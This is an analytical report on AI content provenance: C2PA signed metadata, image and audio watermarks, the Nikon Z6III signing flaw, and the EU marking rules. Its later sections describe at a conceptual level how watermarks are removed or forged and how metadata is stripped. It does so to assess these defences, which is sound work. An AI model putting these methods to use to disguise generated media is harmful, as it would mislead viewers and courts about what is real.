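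Open weights can also protect privacy, because a hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to an AI company. Small firms can build products without paying a large developer for each request or depending on its continued goodwill, which spreads power over the technology more widely. But this independence from the developer also makes abuse hard to stop, so lawmakers cannot keep all of these benefits while requiring the control that a closed service offers.

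### Marginal risk and faked intimate images

Supporters of open release often propose judging an open model by its "marginal risk", meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. By this test, a model is not to blame for providing information that anyone can find in a library. The result depends heavily on which existing tools are taken as the baseline, and the tools for faking intimate images keep changing.

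People made such images with Photoshop long before generative AI, but each picture took skill and time. An open generator with a ready-made adapter adds a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop, but it added less compared with the closed tools of late 2025, because Grok was then undressing strangers in images on request. By July 2026, when NPR asked chatbots to put a woman in a bikini, Google's and OpenAI's refused and the free version of Grok returned an error. The marginal risk of open models without safeguards rises whenever closed services improve their own safeguards.

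The baseline for judging a new release also includes existing open models, so one more generator of the same quality as Stable Diffusion would add little harm. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one, each release can appear to add little while the total harm keeps growing. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in the month Flux came out, which suggests that its better quality and easier fine-tuning brought in new abuse instead of only moving old abuse to a new tool. The first good open video models probably added even more, because fewer comparable models already existed.

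The test should also count lost chances to catch offenders. In a class action against xAI, which was renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026, a woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from one childhood photograph. According to the complaint, the company sent NCMEC only one report, which left out the images and his IP address. That is a poor record, but a developer whose model runs on someone's own computer generally sees no requests and so has nothing to report.

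For this harm, the marginal risk of a new open image or video model is high whenever it is clearly better than what people can already download. In those cases there is a strong argument for filtering sexual content from its training data, even though adapters can restore some of the model's ability to generate it. The argument doesn't extend to open models in general, because a language model that can't generate images or video adds almost nothing to the problem.

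An American court may have to decide how far this duty goes. The plaintiffs in the same lawsuit are now also suing Stability AI, because an app that one offender used allegedly relied on its image tools. They say the company knew from version 2 how to restrict its models and dropped the restrictions for profit. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong" and says it has robust safeguards. The plaintiffs can cite version 2 as evidence that a safer design was feasible, but they will still have to show that it would have prevented these pictures, given how easily users can fine-tune an open model.

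### What the EU code requires of open-source providers

The European Commission's code on marking places the main duty on the provider of a finished system, such as a picture app, who must ensure that its output carries the required marks even if the system is built on someone else's open model. Developers of the underlying models are only "encouraged" to build in a watermark. Most signatories must also forbid users to remove metadata marks, but for systems and models under free and open-source licences, it is enough to describe this as best practice in the documentation. The code also relaxes the rules on protecting signing keys for systems that run on the user's own machine, which is sensible because the user could extract a private key from the software and use it to sign forgeries.

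These rules are adequate for companies that build apps on open models, because a regulator can find the company and test its output. They do little to stop a person who runs a model at home and wants to deceive people, and a note in the documentation will not deter that person. A stricter rule on metadata would not help much either, because no regulator can check whether people delete it on their own computers.

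The Commission could reasonably go beyond encouraging watermarks in model weights. Honest users have little reason to remove them, so a default watermark would identify many ordinary pictures that now carry no mark. Results from text models suggest that the watermark would fade in heavily adapted models, so lawmakers should see durability tests on image generators before they require it.

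## Signed metadata and the C2PA standard

A company that runs an image-generation app, whether its model is open or closed, can attach a signed record of origin to every file the app produces. C2PA's standard, which anyone may use without joining the coalition, calls this record a Content Credential. It can show which program made an image and what other programs later did to it. But viewers can rely on that history only if every program that signed part of it worked correctly.

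### The parts of a Content Credential

Under the C2PA technical specification, each record consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2026). Assertions are statements about the file, and might hold a small preview of the picture or the name of the camera. Every standard record must include an assertion that lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a "hard binding" assertion that ties the record to one particular file (C2PA, 2025).

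The hard binding contains a cryptographic hash of the file. SHA-256, one of the permitted methods, produces a 256-bit hash, which programs usually display as 64 characters. The hash cannot cover the record, because the signing program needs the hash to finish the record. The program therefore reserves space in the file for the record, leaves that space out of the calculation and writes the record there afterwards.

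The claim names the program that made the record and lists each assertion with its hash. It also separates the signer's own statements, the only ones the signer vouches for, from "gathered" ones that came from elsewhere, such as a description that a user typed in.

The signature covers the claim, which contains the hashes of the assertions. One of those assertions contains the hash of the file, so a single signature protects both the assertions and the file. The signer also attaches its certificate. Anyone can make a certificate, so a checking tool checks whether the authority that issued it is on a trust list, which names the authorities whose certificates the tool accepts.

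Certificates often expire long before people stop looking at a picture, so the signing program can ask an independent time-stamping service to confirm when the signature was made. After the certificate expires, a picture with a trusted time-stamp can still pass the check, but one without a time-stamp will fail.

### A picture generated, edited and checked

Suppose an app generates the picture of the flooded railway station and saves it as a PNG file. The user brightens it in a separate photo editor and sends it to a friend, who loads it into a checking tool.

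After the model generates the picture, the app's signing software writes a "created" action with a field marking the content as AI-generated. It hashes the file and puts the hash in the hard binding. Then it hashes each assertion, lists those hashes in the claim, signs the claim with the company's private key and writes the record into the reserved space.

The photo editor has to check the incoming file before using it. It saves the results, copies the app's record into the new file and adds an "ingredient" assertion that points to that record and contains a hash of it. The ingredient here is an earlier version of the picture, but an ingredient can also be something placed inside the picture, such as a logo, or something that helped to make it, such as a prompt. The editor then lists its own actions, computes a new hash for the brightened picture and signs a new claim with its own key.

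The friend's tool finds two records and starts with the newer one. It uses the public key in the editor's certificate to check the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on the trust list. It recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim, then recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the hard binding. Finally, it follows the ingredient assertion to the app's record and checks whether anybody has changed that record since the editor copied it. If every check passes, the friend learns that the app generated the picture with AI and that the editor then brightened it.

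The tool cannot compare the app's hash with the original picture, because the file now contains only the brightened version. The friend therefore has to trust that the editor made that comparison properly when it opened the file. If the picture passes through five programs, an error in any of them can leave a false step in its history.

The table shows what the tool would find if someone interfered with the file. The codes come from C2PA's specification.

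| What someone did | What the tool finds | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The picture matches its hard binding | `assertion.boxesHash.match` |
| Changed one pixel | The picture has a different hash | `assertion.boxesHash.mismatch` |
| Changed the pixel and put the new hash in the hard binding | The hard binding no longer matches the claim | `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` |
| Updated the claim as well | The signature no longer fits the claim | `claimSignature.mismatch` |
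| Signed the new claim with their own key | The certificate does not lead to the trust list | `signingCredential.untrusted` |
| Deleted the app's record before opening the picture in the editor | The editor's record is sound, but the picture's origin is unknown | `ingredient.unknownProvenance` |
| Deleted all the records at the end | Nothing to check | None |

A forger who changes the picture has to change the hard binding, then the claim, then the signature, and cannot produce a trusted signature without a trusted key. But a forger can delete the record without any key. If the tool finds no record in the file, it can look elsewhere, such as at a web address in the file's ordinary metadata or in a separate file with the same name. If it finds no record there either, it has nothing to verify and cannot determine whether the picture is a photograph or AI-generated.

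A mismatch does not prove bad intent either. Resaving a picture with different compression causes the same error as forging part of it, even if the new copy looks identical to the original. The tool may also have found a record that belongs to another file. C2PA advises tools not to display information from an invalid record, and requires a warning if they do. This is sensible because a forger could otherwise benefit from a famous company's name appearing beside a failed check.

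### How a record declares AI content

The declaration that AI made a picture goes in a field called the digital source type. IPTC, the news standards body, maintains the vocabulary for this field. Content that a generative model produced is labelled "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". A photograph in which AI filled in part of the scene would be "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", and an ordinary digital photograph is "digitalCapture". Because the values are fixed and the same in every language, a platform's software can recognise them without interpreting a written description of how someone made the picture.

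C2PA added the field to its list of actions in October 2022. The field gives only a broad category, so it does not distinguish a photograph with a repaired scratch from one in which AI added a crowd. Programs can provide more detail by listing each edit and the region of the picture it affected. But the list may be incomplete, and version 2.3 of the standard recommends that programs declare whether they have included every action.

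According to IPTC, OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all embed Content Credentials in their AI-generated content. A developer that runs its model as an online service can add and sign these credentials on its own servers before the user receives the file, so the private key never leaves its control. A developer that also uses a watermark has to add it before signing, because adding it afterward would change the pixels and the file would no longer match the signed hash.

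An app company that buys access to someone else's model may receive pictures that already carry a provenance record. If the app then adds a logo or makes a smaller copy, the old hash no longer matches, so the app needs to sign the new version and list the original as an ingredient. The same applies to each size of a picture that a website produces. IPTC lists seven commercial signing products, and free software is also available, so a small company does not have to write its own. According to IPTC, most of the cost for newsrooms comes from fitting the signing step into existing systems, and the same is probably true for app companies.

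### Why plain text is difficult

Image, audio and video files can store information about their content separately from the content itself, as can document formats such as PDF and EPUB. A plain text file contains only characters, so it has no separate place for a provenance record. Until recently, C2PA's only solution was to store the record outside the text, in an accompanying file or an online database. That is little use for a chatbot's answer, because people usually copy and paste it into an email or an essay and leave any accompanying file behind.

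Version 2.3 introduced a way to hide the record among the characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors", which normally adjust the appearance of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can write any record as a string of variation selectors, one per byte. A 5,000-byte record would add 5,000 invisible characters to an answer that might have only 500 visible ones.

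Plain text can now carry a signed record, but the record is very fragile. A student who copies one paragraph of an answer may leave it behind, and a student who retypes the answer certainly will. A website that removes unusual characters deletes it unintentionally. If the invisible characters survive but someone corrects a comma, the hash no longer matches. If someone pastes two signed answers into the same document, a checking tool finds two records and reports an error. The method may suit a press release or a contract that should stay exactly as published, but it will identify few chatbot answers because people routinely shorten and rewrite them.

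### Who decides which signers to trust

In January 2024, version 2.0 of the C2PA standard introduced an official trust list and changed what a signature identifies. The list covers certificates for hardware and software, so the signature on a news photograph identifies the tool that signed it, not the newspaper or the photographer. This makes little difference for AI-generated pictures, because the company that runs the generator usually runs the signing software as well.

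Publishers can attach their own name to a picture by adding a second signed statement under an extension to the standard. According to IPTC, the certificate for this costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. IPTC also keeps a list of verified news publishers that checking tools can use. A listing confirms that an organisation publishes news but not that its news is accurate.

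The maker of a signing product has to go through C2PA's conformance programme to get a certificate under the official list. Companies sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their product follows the standard and is secure. The programme also covers checking tools and certificate authorities, and C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, a review by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded to promote the technology, counts the programme's launch among the main advances of 2025.

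Reviewers consider how a product protects its signing key, the environment it runs in and the content before signing. They assess both the design of the product's security and its state when the authority issues the certificate. The certificate records a security level, so a checking tool could treat a signature from a well-protected device differently from one made by an ordinary program. Few viewers will know what these levels mean, but a newsroom or a court might find them useful.

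The programme gives C2PA considerable power, since the public may be suspicious of even an honest signer that is not on the official list. C2PA is a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared technology projects. In July 2026, IPTC listed ten members of its steering committee: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. C2PA announced on 28 July that TikTok had joined them. Several of these companies make products that create or read Content Credentials, so they help govern the programme that assesses their own products.

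Some features of the scheme limit this power. The working group that writes the standard decides by consensus and is open to all members, including more than 400 outside the committee. Checking tools should also let users add other trust lists or accept an individual signer they know. A small news agency could then give its certificate directly to its partners without ever appearing on the official list. However, most people will use whatever list comes with their software. As of September 2025, C2PA had not commissioned an independent review of its specification, although NIST, and the NSA with its partners, had published their own reviews. Because C2PA has so much influence over what people trust, it should commission regular outside reviews and publish them.

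### Versions and the path to ISO

C2PA released version 1.0 of its standard in December 2021 and has revised it often since. Version 2.3, launched in February 2026, added support for plain text and live video. A live broadcast has no finished file to hash, so the signing program has to protect each segment and show that the segments are in order. In July, IPTC knew of successful demonstrations of live video signing but no broadcaster using it in production. C2PA had published version 2.4 by then.

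Frequent revisions to the C2PA standard can fix faults. Version 2.1, from September 2024, addressed all the security weaknesses publicly disclosed by then. But a camera may stay in use for ten years, and its maker may not update it. IPTC notes that Leica's and Nikon's cameras use older versions of C2PA. Verification tools therefore have to accept some outdated features, or many authentic photographs will fail verification.

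C2PA also edited version 2.1 to prepare it for adoption by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), with which it has a formal liaison. The standard already uses ISO formats to store records inside files. Adoption would give governments and companies a stable text to cite in laws and contracts, and would involve national standards bodies as well as C2PA's members. However, it would not make signers more honest, and a formal standard may be slower to correct when someone finds a new weakness.

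### What a valid signature leaves open

A successful check establishes only that the record is well formed, that nobody has altered it or the picture since signing, and that the signer's certificate leads to a trusted authority. If someone photographs a screen showing an AI-generated picture, the camera can correctly record that it captured the image. The signature will be valid, but a viewer will probably conclude, wrongly, that the picture was not AI-generated.

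Viewers can also misjudge how much the signer has vouched for. A photograph's ordinary metadata may include a location, which the hard binding may protect from later changes. Under C2PA's rules, however, the signer is responsible for the location's accuracy only if the signer has repeated it among its own assertions. A checking tool that displays "verified" beside a location the signer has protected but not confirmed would therefore mislead people.

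Gaps in the history are another weakness. IPTC describes the metadata as "removable by design", because many programs have legitimate reasons to delete it. Someone who wants to hide the origin of an AI-generated picture can delete its metadata, then open the picture in an editor that adds a new record. The editor's signature will be valid, although a full check will show that the editor received a file of unknown provenance. A tool that displays only the latest signer hides this gap, so checking tools should show the earliest known step as prominently as the latest.

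Even careful publishers may deliberately break the chain. The standard lets programs redact sensitive details from earlier records, such as where a source took a photograph, as long as they note that something is missing. They may not redact the list of actions, where the declaration of AI use belongs. But many tools do not yet handle redaction well, so IPTC recommends that, before publication, news publishers delete all existing records and add a new one containing only information they are willing to confirm. This protects sources better than unreliable redaction, but if the publisher forgets to repeat a generator's declaration, readers will not see that AI made the picture.

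### How a Nikon camera came to sign an AI picture

In August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Photographers could request a certificate through Nikon's online service and load it onto the camera. Within days Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken.

heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes the method. Horshack copied an image file from a camera without the signing feature onto the Z6III's memory card. The camera has a multiple exposure mode, which merges several shots into one. Horshack used it to combine the foreign image with a black frame, which left the image looking much the same, and the camera signed the result. There was no need to steal the key or break the cryptography, because the camera's own software accepted the wrong picture.

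PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon announced on 5 September that it had suspended the service. Horshack then used the same weakness to obtain a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, not a photograph of a screen. The picture was an obvious joke, but someone could have used the same weakness to sign a forged photograph of a battlefield.

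Nikon issued no new certificates during the suspension, but cameras that already had one could continue to sign. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service, so a forger could keep the certificate by not connecting. Later in September, Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued since the launch and told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This applied to genuine pictures too, because nobody could reliably distinguish them from forgeries that exploited the flaw.

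Even then, public checking tools still accepted the pug picture. A checking tool can detect that a certificate has been revoked only if it queries the certificate authority or if the file contains up-to-date information about the certificate's status. The available tools could query the authority but did not do so by default. When Horshack forced them to, the pictures failed the check, as they should. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to change its default, since Nikon could not fix this part of the problem itself.

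C2PA made the online query optional because it can reveal to an outsider which file someone is checking, which could be dangerous for a journalist examining a leaked photograph. Version 2.3, released after the Nikon failure, keeps the query optional, but a tool that skips it must include a code in its results to indicate this. For a public checking tool, it would be better to make the query by default, let users switch it off, and state clearly on screen when it has skipped the query. Otherwise, most viewers can't tell a revoked signature from a good one.

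The conformance programme might have caught Nikon's flaw, since its requirements cover the security of the content before signing as well as that of the key. But a reviewer would still have had to think of the multiple exposure mode, which Nikon's engineers apparently overlooked. AI apps could have similar oversights. For example, an app that signs whatever its editing tool exports might label an untouched photograph as AI-generated, which would help anyone trying to discredit it.

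The damage from revoking a certificate also depends on how a company manages its keys. If a developer signed every picture with one key for a year and then discovered a flaw, revoking the key's certificate could cast doubt on billions of harmless pictures, and the developer might hesitate to do it. Changing keys often would reduce the number of pictures each revocation affected. With trusted time-stamps, pictures signed with earlier keys could still pass the check after the certificates for those keys expired.

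## Watermarks in images, audio and video

Unlike a Content Credential, a watermark can survive a screenshot, but a detector then has to recognise a faint pattern in a picture that may have lost quality. Companies either add the pattern to a finished picture or build it into the generation process.

### Marking a finished picture

To mark finished pictures, a developer trains two neural networks together. An encoder makes a copy of the picture with tiny changes to its pixels, and a decoder looks for those changes. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google trains such a pair. In each round the encoder marks a picture, and software then damages it at random, for instance by cropping or compressing it. The decoder has to tell damaged pictures that carry the mark from damaged pictures that do not, and training adjusts both networks to reduce its mistakes:

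minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ the random damage. The function ℓ penalizes the decoder when it fails to output +1 for a marked picture or −1 for an unmarked one, and E averages over many pictures and kinds of damage. The final condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked copy below ε. A higher ε makes the mark easier to detect but also easier to see.

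The encoder can also hide a message, a string of bits that might identify the model or the company. A longer message is harder to recover from a damaged picture, so the developer has to balance the message's length against the strength of the mark and the quality of the picture.

Google chose this approach because it works on the output of any generator, so one detector can cover all of them. The drawbacks are that every picture changes slightly and takes a little longer to produce. Google aims to keep the extra time below a tenth of the generation time.

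### Placing the pattern during generation

Tree-Ring hides a watermark in the random noise from which a diffusion model generates an image. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (Zhu, Wang and Gao, 2026) explains how the method works. Tree-Ring applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a mixture of coarse and fine waves, to the starting noise. It puts a pattern of rings at the centre of the result and converts it back into noise, which the model turns into a picture as usual. To check a picture, the detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, repeats the transform and measures the average difference between the expected rings and what it finds. A small difference means the picture is probably marked.

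Stable Signature changes the model instead of the noise. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, and their last component expands it into pixels. Stable Signature fine-tunes that component so that every picture it produces carries a recoverable signature, as *WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes.

Watermarks added during generation need not lower image quality, but they can make a model's output less varied. Detecting them can also be slow, because running a diffusion model backwards takes a lot of computation. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders as platforms start checking most uploads, so slow detection would be a serious problem.

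### How many bits have to match

Suppose a watermark carries a 48-bit message, and the detector reports a mark if at least 41 bits match the message it expects. An unmarked picture contains no message, but the decoder still produces 48 bits, each with an even chance of matching. The chance that 41 or more match is the number of ways this can happen divided by the number of possible messages:

[C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.00000031

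C(48, 41) is the number of ways to choose 41 places out of 48. About three unmarked pictures in ten million would pass by chance.

Suppose heavy compression has damaged a watermarked picture, so that the decoder reads each bit correctly only 85% of the time. On average 40.8 bits will match, slightly fewer than the detector requires. The table shows the effect of lowering that requirement.

| Matches required | False alarms per ten million unmarked pictures | Damaged marks found |
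|---|---|---|
| 41 of 48 | 3 | 57% |
| 38 of 48 | 310 | 90% |
| 36 of 48 | 3,600 | 98% |
| 33 of 48 | 66,000 | 99.9% |

Lowering the detection threshold from 41 to 38 recovers a third of the damaged watermarks but raises the false alarm rate to one in 32,000. A platform that checks a billion unmarked pictures would then have about 31,000 false alarms instead of about 300.

False matches become more likely if the company wants to know which user made a picture. If it gives each of a million users a different random message and compares every picture with all the messages, an unmarked picture has a 27% chance of matching at least one, even if a match requires 41 matching bits. Identifying individual users therefore requires a longer message or a stricter threshold.

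These calculations treat the bits from an unmarked picture as fair coin flips. Researchers often make this assumption. Cao and colleagues used it to set a threshold of 46 matches out of 64, for a false positive rate of about 0.03%. But Gowal and colleagues point out that real decoders usually do not behave like coins, because some bits lean one way. They prefer to run the detector on a large set of pictures known to be unmarked and see how high those score. If k of n such pictures score at least as high as the picture under test, the chance of an unmarked picture doing so is estimated as

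(k + 1) / (n + 1)

A test on 999 unmarked pictures cannot show that a watermark detector wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand. To support a claim of three in ten million, a company would need to test more than three million unmarked pictures, so readers should ask how a developer arrived at any very small error rate.

### What Google has published about SynthID

Google announced its image watermark, SynthID, in August 2023. By October 2025, more than ten billion images and video frames carried it. That total does not show how many separate works are marked, since an eight-second clip at 24 frames a second contributes 192 frames. Other companies have adopted the system, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. A checking tool needs fewer detectors if more generators share one watermark.

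The most detailed results are for SynthID-O, a version that Google supplies to partners, which hides 136 bits in a picture. Gowal and colleagues watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common changes, including rotation, compression, noise and added text. They set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures after the most severe version of each change.

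| | SynthID-O | Best of the other systems tested |
|---|---|---|
| Marks found, changes of random severity | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Marks found, changes at their most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Marks found, severe changes in combination | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Human raters also found fewer visible flaws in pictures marked by SynthID-O than in those marked by its rivals. The results are strong, but Google tested its own product and chose which image changes to test. The tests also covered only a partner version, not the one in Google's own apps.

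Reading the whole message is harder than detecting the mark. After the most severe changes, the decoder still got 98.07% of the bits right. If the errors were spread evenly, only about 7% of pictures would yield all 136 bits correctly. Errors probably cluster in the worst-damaged pictures, so the true share would be higher. A company can also compensate for errors by repeating a short identifier within the message. Even so, it may be able to detect the mark in a damaged picture but not identify the matching database record.

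Some pictures, such as a logo with two flat colours or a nearly blank page, are difficult to mark because they have little detail in which to hide a pattern. Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving some of these unmarked. Google also has to keep supporting old marks. It can improve a detector at any time, but it cannot upgrade the mark in a picture already in circulation, so a weakness in an old encoder remains in every picture it marked.

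### Sound and moving pictures

Audio watermarks work in much the same way, with an encoder making changes too slight to hear. A company can watermark the early parts of an audio or video file while the model is still generating the rest, which hides most of the delay from watermarking.

Video is difficult because its parts may have different origins. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video that reaches a newsroom with some of the scene filmed, some of it generated and the soundtrack replaced. The newsroom could learn nothing about the pictures from a mark in the soundtrack. Gowal and colleagues list marks that cover only a fraction of a work as a problem for future research.

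### Ordinary handling

Good watermarks now survive most of what happens to a picture when people share it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tested Pixel Seal, an open-source watermark from Meta with a 256-bit message, on 500 generated pictures. The detector required 75% of the bits to match, and every picture passed. After JPEG compression, the decoder read 99.8% of the bits correctly on average. In the worst cases, it read 90.2% correctly after 10% of the picture was cropped away and the rest resized, and 90.6% after a simulated screenshot, in which the picture was shrunk, compressed and enlarged again.

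Older methods are less consistent. Cao and colleagues compared seven watermarks, using 100 pictures for each. After compression, five of the seven had a bit accuracy above 99%, but Stable Signature had 85%. Cropping away half of each picture left Stable Signature at 99% but reduced VINE to 52%, close to the 50% that guessing would produce. An average robustness score can therefore hide a complete failure against one very common edit.

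Most tests also apply one change at a time, whereas a picture may pass through several apps before anyone checks it. Jia and colleagues propose measuring durability as the probability that a detector still finds a mark after a realistic series of changes, given that it could find the mark at the start. If pictures go through three steps that each destroy 5% of marks, and the losses are independent, about 86% of the marks survive.

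### Deliberate removal

Deliberate removal can damage a watermark far more than an ordinary upload does, while leaving the picture looking almost the same. Cao and colleagues also tested the seven watermarks against nine removal methods. Stable Signature's average bit accuracy stayed above their 71.9% threshold against only one method. Their own new watermark, WaveMark, stayed above it against eight, and the one that defeated it changed the pictures substantially. WaveMark's result is encouraging, but the attacks came from earlier research, and nobody had yet designed one specifically to defeat it.

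Detection of another recent watermark depends heavily on how hard an attacker tries to remove it. *SERUM* (2026) reports that, in tests on thousands of pictures, its detector found more than 99% of marks after the milder removal attempts, about 90% after harsher ones and 58% after the most destructive. The false positive rate was 1%, ten times as high as in Google's tests, so the detection rates would probably be lower under Google's stricter standard.

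Commercial systems are vulnerable too. *MarkNull* (2026) describes an outside test of SynthID on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3, with Gemini checking for the mark. SynthID withstood one older removal method, but more advanced ones defeated it. Twenty pictures are too few to estimate a success rate, but the test does show that the near-perfect results for ordinary handling do not hold against a skilled attacker. Young and colleagues cite research that removed marks from both images and audio almost perfectly, with little loss of quality.

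### Why no watermark can resist every attacker

A theorem from 2023 suggests that better engineering will not fully solve this. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge quality, meaning how well any candidate output answers the original prompt.
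- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Repeated often enough, these changes must also be able to lead from one good output to almost any other.

A useful detector must have a low false positive rate, so it can flag only a small share of all the good outputs for a prompt. The attacker starts from a marked picture and makes a series of small changes, keeping only those that do not lower the quality. This is a random walk through the set of good pictures. By the second assumption, the result eventually stops depending on the starting picture and is practically a random good picture, which is very unlikely to be one of the few that the detector flags.

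The attacker needs neither the secret key nor any knowledge of the watermarking method. A model weaker than the one that made the picture can be enough, because judging a picture is generally easier than making one. The researchers removed real watermarks from text and images this way, with only a minor loss of quality. They expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

Under the theorem, the final picture must be as good as the original but can differ from it. That difference doesn't matter to someone who wants any convincing photograph of a flooded station, but it may remove a detail that someone needs in a particular face or document. The theorem also assumes that the walk spreads quickly through the good outputs. It does not prove this for any particular generator, so the attack could be slow in practice.

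Weaker watermarks are still useful despite this result. Zhang and colleagues define a weak watermark as one that resists only a specified set of changes, such as compression and small crops. Such a watermark can keep generated pictures out of future training data, make large-scale deception harder and trace a picture that someone has copied unchanged. Most people who share a generated picture are not trying to hide anything, and many of those who are will make little effort to remove the watermark. Policies that rely on watermarks should therefore account for the fact that they identify ordinary AI content well but rarely catch a determined forger.

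### Removal can leave its own traces

Removing a watermark from a picture may leave traces that forensic detectors can recognise. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, tested six removal methods and trained a separate detector to recognise the output of each. With a target false positive rate of 1%, every detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures. A single detector trained on all six methods caught 97.6%. The researchers then examined 750 pictures from five of the methods and found only one that had lost its watermark, still resembled the original and escaped forensic detection.

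This gives investigators a limited second chance. The forensic detectors were trained on labelled examples of the removal methods they were meant to detect, and the study does not show that they would detect a new one. A trace also shows only that someone processed the picture, not that AI made it, since many of the pictures in the experiment had never carried a watermark and some were ordinary photographs. Goonatilake and Ateniese also show that removal without any trace is possible in theory under idealised conditions, and future methods may come closer to that.

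### Forged marks

An attacker may also forge a watermark, either to make a genuine photograph of a crime look like AI output or to blame a company for an abusive picture that its generator never made. Zhu and colleagues report that, for several watermarks placed during generation, attackers who had seen a single marked picture could alter unmarked ones so that the detector accepted nearly all of them as marked.

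Protection against removal and protection against forgery can conflict. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found that Stable Signature resisted forgery but was easy to remove, while Gaussian Shading, which hides its message in the starting noise, was hard to remove but easy to forge. Which weakness matters more depends on how the watermark is used. Missing watermarks may be the more common problem for a platform that uses them only to add an "AI-generated" label, but a forged watermark is much worse than a missing one if a court treats it as evidence of who made a picture.

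Developers can make forgery harder by tying the mark to the content. Google trains its encoder so that a pattern taken from one picture is unlikely to work on another. Zhu and colleagues use what the picture shows to decide where to place the pattern and at which stage of generation to add it. A company can also keep fingerprints of everything it generates and accept a mark only if the picture resembles one on record. A forger would then have to imitate the mark and choose a picture close to one the company had produced.

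When creators use watermarks to prove ownership, a rival can add a second mark to the same picture and claim to have been first. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) proposes an alternative without a hidden mark. A cryptographic function uses the author's identity and the prompt to determine the random noise from which the model starts. In a dispute, the author reveals these inputs and shows that they produce a picture very like the contested one. In the researchers' tests, the chance that a random attempt would match as closely was below 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The method could settle disputes between artists, but authors must use it when they generate the picture, and it cannot identify the work of someone who wants to stay anonymous.

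Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to change an insignificant detail in a genuine photograph. The tool correctly adds its watermark, and a simple checker then reports the whole photograph as AI-generated. Improving the watermark cannot prevent this, because the attacker has not forged anything. The researchers recommend showing viewers which part of the picture changed, along with a small copy of the original. That information has to come from signed metadata.

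### Using signed metadata and a watermark together

OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials metadata to its generated images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it also began adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the watermark is meant to preserve a signal if the metadata is lost. The company extended SynthID to audio on 31 July, and in October it began marking text in the EU with a different method.

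A watermark can also help recover the lost record if it contains the record's database number. A fingerprint can serve the same purpose, but Gowal and colleagues note that false matches become more common as the database grows, and storing a fingerprint of every generated picture is expensive.

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker might find if a company linked a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint to one another. The record has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint have five each. Of the 60 combinations that could occur in practice, only 20 justify high confidence that the file is the one the company signed, and a fingerprint alone is never enough. In those 20, either the file still carries a valid record whose hash matches, or a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches.

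Requiring a matching hash limits recovery. A recovered record can pass if a platform only deletes the metadata, but many platforms also compress the picture. The hash then no longer matches, and the result drops to low confidence even though the watermark is intact.

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results by default and leave the rest to forensic specialists. This is sensible for checking whether anyone has changed a file, but too strict for checking whether AI was involved, because a watermark with a very low false positive rate is good evidence of AI involvement even in a compressed copy. Jia and colleagues argue for judging each piece of evidence by the specific claim it can support. When a public tool finds only a watermark, it could follow that advice by reporting "processed with this company's AI tools" and nothing about the rest of the picture's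 history.

### When two signals disagree

Checking tools usually examine signed metadata and watermarks separately, so a picture can pass both checks even when the two contradict each other. To demonstrate this, Nemecek and colleagues marked 500 AI-generated pictures with Pixel Seal, then signed them with a C2PA record that mentioned only editing and left out the field for AI generation. They did not have to break any cryptography. A public checking tool for Content Credentials presented one of these pictures as edited by a person. It warned only that it did not recognise the researchers' certificate, and a certificate from a trusted authority would have prevented that warning.

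A checker that looks at both signals can notice the conflict, and the table shows how it might interpret each combination.

| Signed record | AI watermark | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
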